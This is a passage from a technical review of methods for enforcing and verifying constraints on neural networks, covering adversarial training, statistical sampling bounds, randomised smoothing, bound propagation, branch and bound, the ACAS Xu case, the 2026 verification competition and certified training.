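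Penalties and multipliers leave some violations because neither supplies a gradient at a point once the network satisfies the constraint there. Later steps that improve the fit can then push the slope below zero again. In a related task with no data to fit, the penalty reached zero and the network stopped changing. Wiedemann and colleagues propose a neural slack variable, a second network whose strictly positive outputs serve as targets for the first network's slope. It keeps supplying a gradient after the violations disappear. Its counts of zero violations still cover only the test points and do not prove that the constraint holds between them. When the task was to learn convex functions of four or five variables, every run had violations.

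In this test the monotone architecture, which guarantees the constraint, also fitted the data better than every method that relied on training to enforce it. But with a more flexible network built from sine waves, the slack method did better, with an error of 0.071 against 0.081 for the monotone architecture. With this network the penalty fell to nearly zero while violations persisted between the training points, much as in the spike example. The plain Lagrangian method violated the constraint at 49% of points.

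Enforcing a constraint on every input requires a separate multiplier for each input. For large input sets, engineers approximate the multipliers with a second network. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard update then makes training oscillate severely, and adding a quadratic penalty helps to stabilise it.

According to *CG4AI* (2026), Chamon and Ribeiro showed that any class of functions that can be learned from examples can also be learned under constraints. But their guarantee is probabilistic and concerns new inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

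### Adversarial training

Local robustness concerns the worst input in a neighbourhood, and nobody knows in advance which input that is. Adversarial training searches for it. For examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a radius ε, the ideal objective is the average over i of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ).

Computing this maximum exactly is impractical for large networks. The usual search starts at a random point in the neighbourhood and takes several gradient steps that raise the loss, moving back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the neighbourhood. Training then updates θ using the input the search found. With ten search steps, each update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

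Adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the loss at the input found by its search cannot exceed the true maximum. A low value may mean that the network is robust or that the search failed. Suppose we search for the largest output of N + S within 0.1 of x = 0.45. The true maximum is 2, at the top of the spike. The spike fills only a thousandth of the neighbourhood and the function is flat everywhere else, so from almost any starting point the gradient is zero and the search returns 1. It would need about 3,000 random starts for a 95% chance of finding the spike.

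Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks like those used in training, and they tend to be more accurate than networks trained for certificates. However, a stronger attack may still succeed, and ruling that out requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a trained network violates its constraint on a fraction p of inputs. The probability that n independent random inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If none of n such inputs violates the constraint, the violation rate is therefore at most about 3/n with 95% confidence.

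At 95% confidence, 3,000 samples with no violations bound the violation rate at 0.1%, and a bound of one in a million takes three million such samples. Raising the confidence level to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many samples for the same bound.

The rule assumes that the engineer fixes the network before drawing the samples. Suppose she has 20 candidate networks that each fail on 0.1% of inputs, and she runs 3,000 fresh tests on each. On average, one will pass every test by luck, and if she deploys that one, the stated confidence is wrong.

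The samples must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use. If some inputs become up to k times as likely after deployment, the violation rate can become up to k times as high, so with k = 50 a rate of 0.1% can rise to 5%. The guarantee fails completely against an attacker, who can find a single violating input and submit it every time.

### Randomised smoothing

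One way to avoid guessing the future distribution is to sample around each input as it arrives, using noise that the engineer chooses. Randomised smoothing does this for classifiers. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and returns the class that f is most likely to give. If that class has probability at least p, with p above 1/2, then g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

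R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96.

The formula comes from a worst case. Shifting the input also shifts the noise distribution. For a shift of a given length, the class loses the most probability when f's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. Even then, the class keeps more than half the probability as long as the shift is shorter than R.

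Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so g has to estimate it from noisy copies of the input. If f gives the same class to all n copies, then p is at least about 1 − 3/n with 95% confidence. With 1,000 copies the certified radius is then 2.75σ, and with 100,000 it is 4.01σ, so a hundred times the computation extends the radius by less than half. The sampling has to be repeated for every new input.

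More noise gives a larger radius but hides more of the image. Changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.1 moves it a distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, a radius of 2.8 requires σ to be about 0.7, on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. Few classifiers could give nearly all the copies the same label under so much noise.

The certificate assumes nothing about where x came from, so a shift in the inputs cannot invalidate it. However, a shift can introduce inputs on which f's predictions vary under noise, leaving little or nothing to certify for g. An attacker who stays within R cannot change the answer unless the estimate of p was wrong, which has a probability of up to 5% per input at this confidence level. The certificate does not cover perturbations larger than R. It also applies only to g, so an engineer who deploys f to save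 computation has no certificate.

### Scenario optimisation and noisy systems

The 3/n rule needs a finished network, but scenario optimisation can also use the samples for some of the fitting. In the simplest case, an engineer records a network's outputs at 3,000 random inputs and sets a limit t equal to the largest. With 95% confidence, at most 0.1% of future outputs will exceed t, even though t came from the same samples. This works because only one sample determines t. A fresh output exceeds t only if it is the largest of all 3,001, which has a probability of 1 in 3,001.

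The argument extends to convex problems, in which a blend of two permitted solutions is always permitted. If such a problem has d adjustable numbers, at most d of the samples determine its solution. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use a standard formula for the number of samples:

N ≥ 2(ln(1/δ) + d)/ε.

The fitted solution then violates its constraints on at most a fraction ε of the sampling distribution, with confidence 1 − δ. For δ = 10⁻⁹, d = 10 and ε = 0.001, about 61,000 samples are enough. The number of input variables does not appear in the formula. Training a whole network is not a convex problem, so Kong and colleagues keep the earlier layers fixed and use the samples to fit only the last layer.

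They apply this to systems that random noise constantly disturbs, such as an aircraft in gusty wind. The aim is to prove that the system reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe region, with probability at least 95%. A network V assigns a number to every state and serves as the certificate if it satisfies four constraints:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
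- Outside the goal and the unsafe region, V falls on average as time passes.

If a quantity starts at 1, never goes below zero and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches β is at most 1/β. With β = 20, the quantity therefore stays below 20 with at least the required 95% probability.

Kong and colleagues trained such certificates in two ways. For a hard guarantee, they divided the state space into cells and used interval bound propagation to bound the worst violation in each. The training loss is a weighted sum of these bounds, so a loss of zero proves that V satisfies the constraints at every state. For a statistical guarantee, they fitted the last layer to a million random states. The table compares the two for geometric Brownian motion, a standard model in which the noise grows with the state.

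| State variables | Time with hard bounds | Cells | Time with sampling | States possibly in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 seconds | 607 | 92 seconds | 0.013% |
| 3 | 11 minutes | 7,319 | 93 seconds | 0.013% |
| 4 | 71 minutes | 61,228 | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
| 5 | 32 hours | 342,208 | 31 seconds | 0.0056% |
| 10 | Not run | – | 94 seconds | 0.013% |

The two methods ran on different computers, but that cannot explain the difference between 32 hours and 31 seconds. Hard bounds are still practical for some real machines. A method using them produced a controller and a certificate together for a three-variable model of a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft in about 23 hours.

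The sampling guarantee has a confidence level of 1 − 10⁻⁹, but it is weaker than its small percentages make it seem. In a ten-dimensional box, a smaller box with 0.013% of the volume can span 41% of the range of every variable, and a path through the state space could easily cross such a region. The certified probability of reaching the goal holds only if V satisfies its constraints there too, which the samples cannot establish. The system also does not visit states at random, and its dynamics or an opponent may steer it towards the uncovered region.

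The last-layer fit was still essential. When Kong and colleagues skipped it and kept the certificate from ordinary training, every case had at least one sampled state that violated a constraint.

### How a low error rate can hide many failures

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove that the number of well-chosen examples needed to show that a network is correct on every input can grow exponentially with the length of the input. They study functions of n bits and count the labelled examples needed to rule out every incorrect function in a given class.

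Their proof selects t of the n input bits and builds a network, which they call a deceiver, for each of the 2ᵗ patterns those bits can take. Each deceiver computes the correct function except on inputs that match its pattern, where it always gives the same answer. No input matches two patterns, so one example can expose at most one deceiver. Exposing them all takes at least 2ᵗ examples, and t can be as large as n.

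Deceivers require few additional components. In a threshold circuit, whose units output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold, one more unit is enough. In a simplified version of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, one more attention head and six more coordinates in the internal representation are enough. Some functions can be certified within the smaller class using a number of examples that grows only polynomially with n, but require exponentially many once the class allows these additions.

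Certification still requires exponentially many examples even if the number of mistakes allowed grows polynomially with n. Certifying a constant error rate requires far fewer, but with 100 input bits, an error rate of one in a million allows about 10²⁴ wrong answers.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for the problem in ordinary training. They trained 150 Transformers for each of three number lengths (8, 10 and 12 bits) to recognise whether a binary addition is correct. All the models they evaluated had passed training and validation checks covering up to 20,000 pairs of numbers each. On a large held-out set, 1 of the 150 models made errors with 8-bit numbers, 10 with 10-bit numbers and 44 with 12-bit numbers. The faulty 10-bit models had a median of only five errors each, and no two of them failed on the same input. Ten hand-picked examples would expose all ten models, but a 95%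 chance of catching them all with random examples would require 3,010,601, about 96% of the held-out set.

The lower bound applies to anyone who sees only inputs and outputs, but not to a verifier that can detect an additional unit directly by reading the weights. The bound also covers every network in the class, including the worst ones, which training may seldom produce, although training alone did produce the ten faulty addition models.

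## Verifying a network after training

Random tests can miss a spike in the network's output that covers one ten-thousandth of the input interval. A verifier can rule out such spikes because it works from the network's weights, which determine the output at every input.

### Writing the network as equations

A ReLU network consists of linear equations with one choice at each neuron. If its input z is at least 0, the neuron is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Fixing the choice at every neuron leaves a linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities that computers can solve quickly even with many variables.

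On [−1, 1], the first neuron of N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) is always active, so N(x) = x + 1 − ReLU(x). Only the second neuron can be either active or inactive, and these are the two cases in the earlier hand proof that N(x) ≤ 1.

Mixed-integer programming represents the choice by a variable b that can only be 0 or 1. In the encoding described by Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, y = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1 becomes

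x = y − s, with y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, y ≤ 1 − b and s ≤ b.

Setting b = 0 forces s = 0, so y = x. Setting b = 1 forces y = 0, so x is at most 0. A solver can then maximise x + 1 − y over both cases. The encoding requires upper and lower bounds on each neuron's input in advance, which generally requires a bounded input set.

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a search over true-or-false choices with a specialised solver, in this case for linear arithmetic. In the worst case, a simple encoding of n ReLUs requires the solver to check 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) postpones most of these choices. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and allows their values to violate the ReLU function temporarily. It repairs these violations as it searches, and splits the problem into cases for a ReLU only after repairing that ReLU five times.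 Each split narrows the possible values of other neurons, so splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues showed that verification is hard by turning logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU computes this clause:

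1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

If at least one of a, b and "not c" is true, the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause outputs 1. Otherwise, the clause outputs 0. The network adds up the clause outputs, so its output equals the number of clauses only when every clause is satisfied. A verifier that could quickly find the largest output of any such network could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT and every other problem in the class NP, which no known algorithm can do.

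Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction also has to exclude values such as 0.5. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that the original proof got this step wrong. It required ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, but the sum is 0 at x = 0.5, so that value is not excluded. Requiring ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) to equal 1/2 works, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it. Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the problem is in NP, and showed that it remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

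The theorem concerns the worst case. Unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm, no complete verifier is fast on every ReLU network, but a particular network can still be easy to verify. The exponential growth comes from unstable neurons, those that are active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others. N has only one. The spiked network N + S has four, whose active and inactive states could combine in 16 ways, but only five combinations occur on [−1, 1]. Shrinking the input set usually makes more neurons stable. Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs the network has.

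Verification tools can handle even networks built from 3-SAT problems. The 2026 verification competition included 100 such networks, with up to 100 true-or-false variables each. Trying every assignment for the largest would take about 10³⁰ evaluations, yet Ladner and colleagues report that four tools solved all 100.

One input is enough to show that a network violates its constraint, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. But a proof that no such input exists may have to cover exponentially many cases.

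### Bound propagation

A verifier can often avoid separate cases by bounding the output over all of them at once. Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each neuron. For a layer that computes Wx + b, the new bounds are

lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. For N, the first neuron lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 1], so IBP places the output in [0 − 1, 2 − 0] = [−1, 2]. The true range is [0, 1], so this proves nothing about N(x) ≤ 1. The bound of 2 would require x to be 1 in the first neuron and at most 0 in the second. IBP allows this because it does not record that both neurons read the same x.

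Splitting the interval tightens the bound but cannot prove N(x) ≤ 1. On a piece from a to a + w inside [0, 1], the first neuron is at most a + w + 1 and the second is at least a, so the upper bound on N(x) is 1 + w, which exceeds 1 however narrow the piece. Proving the weaker constraint N(x) ≤ 1.1 takes ten pieces of width 0.1 on [0, 1] and one for all of [−1, 0], where the bound is already 1. Cutting every input into ten pieces gives 100,000 boxes for five inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for a 28 by 28 image.

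The looseness also grows with depth. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the example of a layer that replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference. Applying the layer twice doubles both inputs, so if they lie in [−1, 1], the true range is [−2, 2], but IBP returns [−4, 4]. After ten such layers, the true range is [−32, 32], and IBP returns [−1024, 1024].

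Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It leaves stable neurons exact and encloses each unstable one between two straight lines. If the neuron's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

In N, the first neuron is exactly x + 1 and the second is at least αx. Therefore

N(x) ≤ x + 1 − αx = 1 + (1 − α)x ≤ 2 − α.

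With α = 0 the upper bound is 2, as with IBP. With α = 1 it is 1, which proves the constraint in one pass without splitting. The other line gives N(x) ≥ (x + 1) − (x + 1)/2, which is never negative, so the two bounds recover the exact range [0, 1].

CROWN propagates bounds of this kind with fixed slopes. Its successor, α-CROWN, uses gradient steps to adjust a separate α for each unstable neuron. For N, the bound 2 − α falls as α rises, so the steps push α towards 1. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the result is still sound if the search stops early, though it may be looser. Engineers can also train a network so that its bounds are tight.

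Memory limits the size of network that can be bounded this way. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 GB on a graphics processor (GPU) to bound a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs. Splitting both the weights and the bound calculations between two GPUs halved the memory on each. However, their implementation then had to use interval bound propagation (IBP) for some hidden neurons in deeper networks, and the final bounds of a six-layer network changed by more than 700. Splitting only the weights left the bounds identical but reduced peak memory by 34–39% on wide networks.

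### Branch and bound

Even the best slopes can leave a gap. The tent-shaped function

T(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and returns to 0 at x = 1. Suppose we want to prove T(x) ≤ 0.6 on [−1, 1]. Both neurons are unstable, and the linear bounds above give

T(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2α(x − 0.5).

This is 1 − α at x = 1 and 3α at x = −1, so the best choice is α = 0.25, which gives an upper bound of 0.75. The verifier cannot prove the constraint this way, and it has no counterexample either.

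Branch and bound handles this by splitting on an unstable neuron, here ReLU(x). If the neuron is inactive, then x ≤ 0, which makes the second neuron inactive too, so T(x) = 0. If it is active, then T(x) ≤ x − 2α(x − 0.5), and setting α = 0.5 gives an upper bound of exactly 0.5, so one split is enough to prove the constraint.

If the bounds are still inconclusive, the verifier splits again. The method is complete because, in the worst case, the verifier fixes every neuron and each remaining case is a linear program that it can solve exactly. IBP alone would not be enough at that step. For example, after the split at x = 0 has fixed both neurons of N, IBP still gives an upper bound of 2 on the right half of the interval.

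The same procedure finds the spike in N + S. In one case, ReLU(x − 0.5) is active and ReLU(x − 0.5001) is inactive, which confines x to the interval from 0.5 to 0.5001. The output there is 1 + 10,000(x − 0.5), and a linear program finds its maximum of 2.

Verifiers usually search for a counterexample while they tighten the bounds on the network's output. To check a limit on the maximum output, they get a lower bound on that maximum from any tested input and an upper bound from bound propagation. The verifier can stop once the lower bound exceeds the limit, which disproves the property, or the upper bound is within the limit, which proves it. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) improves the counterexample search with an optimiser that represents each ReLU exactly. In the paper's tests, the optimiser's running time grew polynomially, while that of mixed-integer programming grew exponentially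 with the number of 0-or-1 variables. The optimiser can miss the worst input, so the proof still depends on bound propagation.

Current verifiers are fast largely because they process many cases together. The β-CROWN technique uses Lagrange multipliers to include each split's conditions in the linear bounds, so it does not have to solve a linear program for every case. A GPU can then bound thousands of cases in parallel.

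The choice of neuron to split on also matters. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, try out candidate splits two levels deep before choosing one. In one of their two verifiers, each split scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of further neurons it settles on each side. Settling five on each side scores 2.3, while settling nine on one and one on the other scores only 0.8, because the second side would still need a lot of work. Across the two verifiers, lookahead solved up to 57% more instances than existing rules.

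Some constraints need a different kind of split. If an attacker may change any five pixels of a 28 by 28 image, a verifier must cover about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits on groups of pixels and proves many sets safe at once. On fully connected networks, it verified 87% of the candidate images for five-pixel changes, in 75 seconds on average, compared with 42.5% for the best earlier method. It passes unresolved cases to a mixed-integer solver, so the guarantee also depends on that solver being sound.

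### Aircraft collision avoidance, 2017 and 2026

The best-known test of these methods is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Its developers explored replacing the table with 45 networks that take up less than 3 MB in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers. It takes five numbers as input, which describe the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to either side.

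Earlier certification work used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out errors between the tested points. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and tried to prove them with Reluplex. Property 1 requires that if the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "no turn" stays below a fixed threshold (lower scores are better). Properties 3 and 4 forbid the "no turn" advice in certain situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead.

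| Property | Networks tested | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
| 3 | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | 42 | Proved for all | 3.5 hours |
| 6 | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7 | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

For property 1, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits across the 41 networks, or about 37,000 per network. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible combinations of active and inactive units, so Reluplex avoided checking almost all of them individually. Proof time also depended heavily on the size of the input region. At one test point, proving that the advice stayed the same took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 in each input and four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

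The violation of property 8 confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the original table that had also appeared in simulations. The developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but the developers decided the behaviour was acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the property had been written without allowing for this.

The 2026 competition used the same networks and properties, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. Three tools solved all 186 queries, including property 7. On property 1, the tool PyRAT took one to three seconds on each of the 45 networks. Better hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but nnenum, which ran without a GPU, solved 98% of the queries.

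Comparing two copies of a network has become practical too. Proving robustness over the whole input space requires two copies, and in 2017 Katz and colleagues could do it only for small networks. In 2026 four tools solved all 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks, although every query had a counterexample, which is easier to find than a proof.

### The 2026 competition

Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 queries in 24 groups. Most groups had a total time limit of about six hours or less, which left between 20 seconds and several minutes for a typical query. A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. The best tool in each group then received 100 points, and the others received points in proportion to their scores.

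| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 | 94% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 92% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 79% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 78% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,150 | 59% | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665 | 46% | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650 | 46% | 10 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 8% | 955 |

The two leading tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. SuperSimple does not branch. It searches for a counterexample, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. This resolves almost half the queries. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months, using the AI coding tool Claude Code to write the program.

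The high overall percentages partly reflect the mix of queries, since almost a third came from one group of small text classifiers that the top two tools solved completely. Results for α,β-CROWN on individual groups vary more:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Time limit per query | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 | 100% |
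| VGGNet16, for photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 200 | 80% |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 45 | 80% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 200 | 61.5% |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries, though some allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller, with just two or three layers, and are tiny compared with language models, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. For the traffic sign networks, which round many internal values to −1 or 1, the tools solved queries only by finding violations and never proved a constraint.

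The choice of queries also affects these figures. The developers of α,β-CROWN proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer groups and removed queries that basic linear bounds could prove, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, compared with the winner's 123. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is poorly suited to confirming it because its designers removed the queries for which an attack found a counterexample. A tool that wrongly declared every constraint satisfied might therefore also score 200. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, which is another reason for caution.

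The count of incorrect answers includes both false proofs and invalid counterexamples. False proofs are more dangerous because someone may rely on them, whereas invalid counterexamples waste time but don't certify anything. Agate's total is high largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples.

False proofs are also harder to detect, since the organisers usually notice one only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports the constraint as satisfied if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that such answers are unsound, but the tool gave 204 of them on the main track and received only two penalties in total. The organisers eventually want to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

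### Real-number proofs and rounded arithmetic

The deployed network rounds its calculations, and the details of this rounding can determine whether a constraint proved over the real numbers still holds. For N, let x = 3/2²⁵, which is about 0.00000009. In 32-bit arithmetic, x + 1 rounds up to about 1.00000012, and subtracting x leaves about 1.00000003. If the program stores this result in 32 bits, the result rounds to exactly 1 and satisfies the constraint. If the program performs the last subtraction in 64 bits, the output exceeds 1, even though the weights and the real-number proof are the same.

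An excess of 0.00000003 rarely matters by itself, but larger networks perform millions of such operations. The order of these operations affects the result because rounded addition can give different answers for (a + b) + c and a + (b + c), and the ONNX file does not determine which result a given machine will compute. Manino and colleagues cite evidence that the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs that neural network verifiers produce.

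The verifier's own calculations may also contain rounding errors. Reluplex used 64-bit arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 0.000001. Katz and colleagues state that this process increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

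Under the 2026 competition rules, the organisers check each submitted counterexample by running its input through a fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. A tool still earns points for a violation that depends on the output tolerance, but that violation cannot refute another tool's proof. Fixing the version makes the verdicts reproducible. However, ONNX Runtime also rounds, so a borderline counterexample could pass on one system and fail on another. The rules do not require a check that a proof over real numbers also holds for the deployed program.

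In principle, engineers can close the gap by verifying the program itself. Tools for checking ordinary software can reason about exact 32-bit behaviour. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 short C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and incorrect answers for 3%, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was wrong. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Some of the programs call mathematical functions such as tanh, whose exact rounding varies between software libraries, but giving the tools explicit code for these functions hardly helped.

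The tools have improved since an earlier version of the benchmark appeared in 2023, though not steadily. For now, an engineer who needs a guarantee for a large deployed network has to prove that it satisfies the constraint in real-number arithmetic with some margin, and separately show that rounding errors on the hardware it runs on stay within that margin.

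## Training a network so that it can be verified

A verifier can fail to prove that a network satisfies a constraint, even when it does, because the bounds the verifier computes are too loose. Certified training computes bounds during training and adjusts the weights until the bounds are tight enough for a proof. Most of the research concerns the local robustness of image classifiers.

### Minimising a guaranteed bound

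An ordinary loss depends only on a network's outputs, so it has the same value for N(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) and 1 − ReLU(−x), which are the same function on [−1, 1]. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives tighter bounds for the second form, so a training objective that includes the IBP bound favours it. A single IBP pass can prove that the second form is at most 1.

For a classifier, the bound concerns the lead of the correct class over each rival. Let m_j be the score of the correct class minus the score of class j. The usual classification loss, called cross-entropy, is

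ln(1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j)),

which falls as the leads grow. Certified training replaces each m_j with its IBP lower bound. Since a smaller lead can only raise the loss, the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training minimises a lower bound.

Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by 2 on the original image and by 1 on the worst image an attack finds. IBP guarantees only that the lead is at least −0.5. The loss is then 0.13 on the original image, 0.31 on the attacked one and 0.97 at the IBP bound, so the true worst-case loss lies between 0.31 and 0.97. Once training pushes the IBP bound on the lead above 0, the bound certifies that image.

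IBP bounds can be too wide to be useful at the start of training, so engineers start with a radius of 0 and increase it gradually. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, spreads the increase over 80 of the 160 passes through the training images for a standard CIFAR-10 test. The radius in that test is 2/255, which means an attacker may change every colour value in a photograph by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels.

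Training on the IBP bound alone produces networks that are easy to verify but not very accurate. The best earlier result from IBP-only training that De Palma lists on the test is 68.1% standard accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) and 56.2% certified accuracy.

### Mixing the bound with an attack

Newer methods combine the IBP bound with the adversarial loss. A mixing weight α between 0 and 1 sets the balance, with α = 0 giving adversarial training and α = 1 giving pure IBP training. Three methods are common:

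- MTL-IBP mixes the two losses: (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss.
- CC-IBP mixes the leads first, and computes the loss from (1 − α) × the lead under attack + α × the IBP bound on the lead.
- SABR applies IBP to a smaller box, with α times the full radius, around an input found by an attack. The box stays inside the allowed neighbourhood.

In the two-class example with α = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 0.64. CC-IBP averages the leads of 1 and −0.5 to get 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.58. The CC-IBP loss is never higher than the MTL-IBP loss for the same α, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the leads.

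The best value of α can be very small. On CIFAR-10, De Palma uses 0.01 for CC-IBP at radius 2/255 and 0.5 at radius 8/255. Even a weight of 0.01 can matter, because IBP bounds can be extremely loose. If the lead under attack is 1 but IBP guarantees only −100, the mixed lead with α = 0.01 is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so training still strongly pushes the network towards tighter bounds.

When α is below 1, a low loss no longer proves that the network is robust throughout the neighbourhood. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (Xu and Singh, 2025) acknowledges that SABR's loss is not a sound bound. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a box with 1% of the neighbourhood's radius fills only 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴ of its volume. A verifier therefore has to certify the network after training, usually with branch and bound.

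Mixing has improved both kinds of accuracy. The best earlier CC-IBP result in De Palma's comparison has 80.1% standard and 63.8% certified accuracy at radius 2/255, about 12 and 8 percentage points more than pure IBP training. Some of the certified accuracy depends on the stronger verifier. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) collected figures in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* showing that incomplete verification certified 51.4% of images for a published MTL-IBP network, and branch and bound raised this to 63.2%.

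Researchers call these mixtures "expressive losses" because changing α moves the loss continuously from the adversarial lower bound to the IBP upper bound. The term does not refer to the range of functions the network can represent, which depends on the architecture and is the same for every α.

### Why loose bounds have trained best

The best training methods based on bound propagation use IBP, even though its bounds are the loosest and so the furthest from the true worst case. De Palma attributes IBP's success to its smoother and more continuous loss, which is easier to optimize with gradient descent.

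A tighter method can produce jumps in the bounds even for a single neuron. Linear bound propagation often gives the line underneath ReLU(z) a slope of 1 if the positive part of the input range is longer than the negative part, and 0 otherwise. Suppose z ranges from −1 to u. At u = 0.99 the lower line is 0, but at u = 1.01 it is z, which reaches −1 at the left end of the range. A tiny change in the weights can therefore move the lower bound on the neuron's output from 0 to −1. IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases and its upper bound is u, so neither jumps.

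One response is CROWN-IBP, which uses IBP for the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN bounds for the output. Training can gradually shift from the CROWN-IBP loss to the pure IBP loss. Kaulen and colleagues found that the best balance depends on the perturbation radius. At 2/255, their best settings kept most or all of the weight on the tighter bounds until the end of training. At 8/255, their best settings ended with at most 6% of the weight on those bounds.

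The tighter bounds helped at the smaller radius. The CROWN-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy had 76.3% standard and 60.9% certified accuracy, compared with 69.2% and 56.0% for its IBP counterpart. Loose bounds are therefore not an advantage in themselves. Methods that mix IBP with attacks did better than both.

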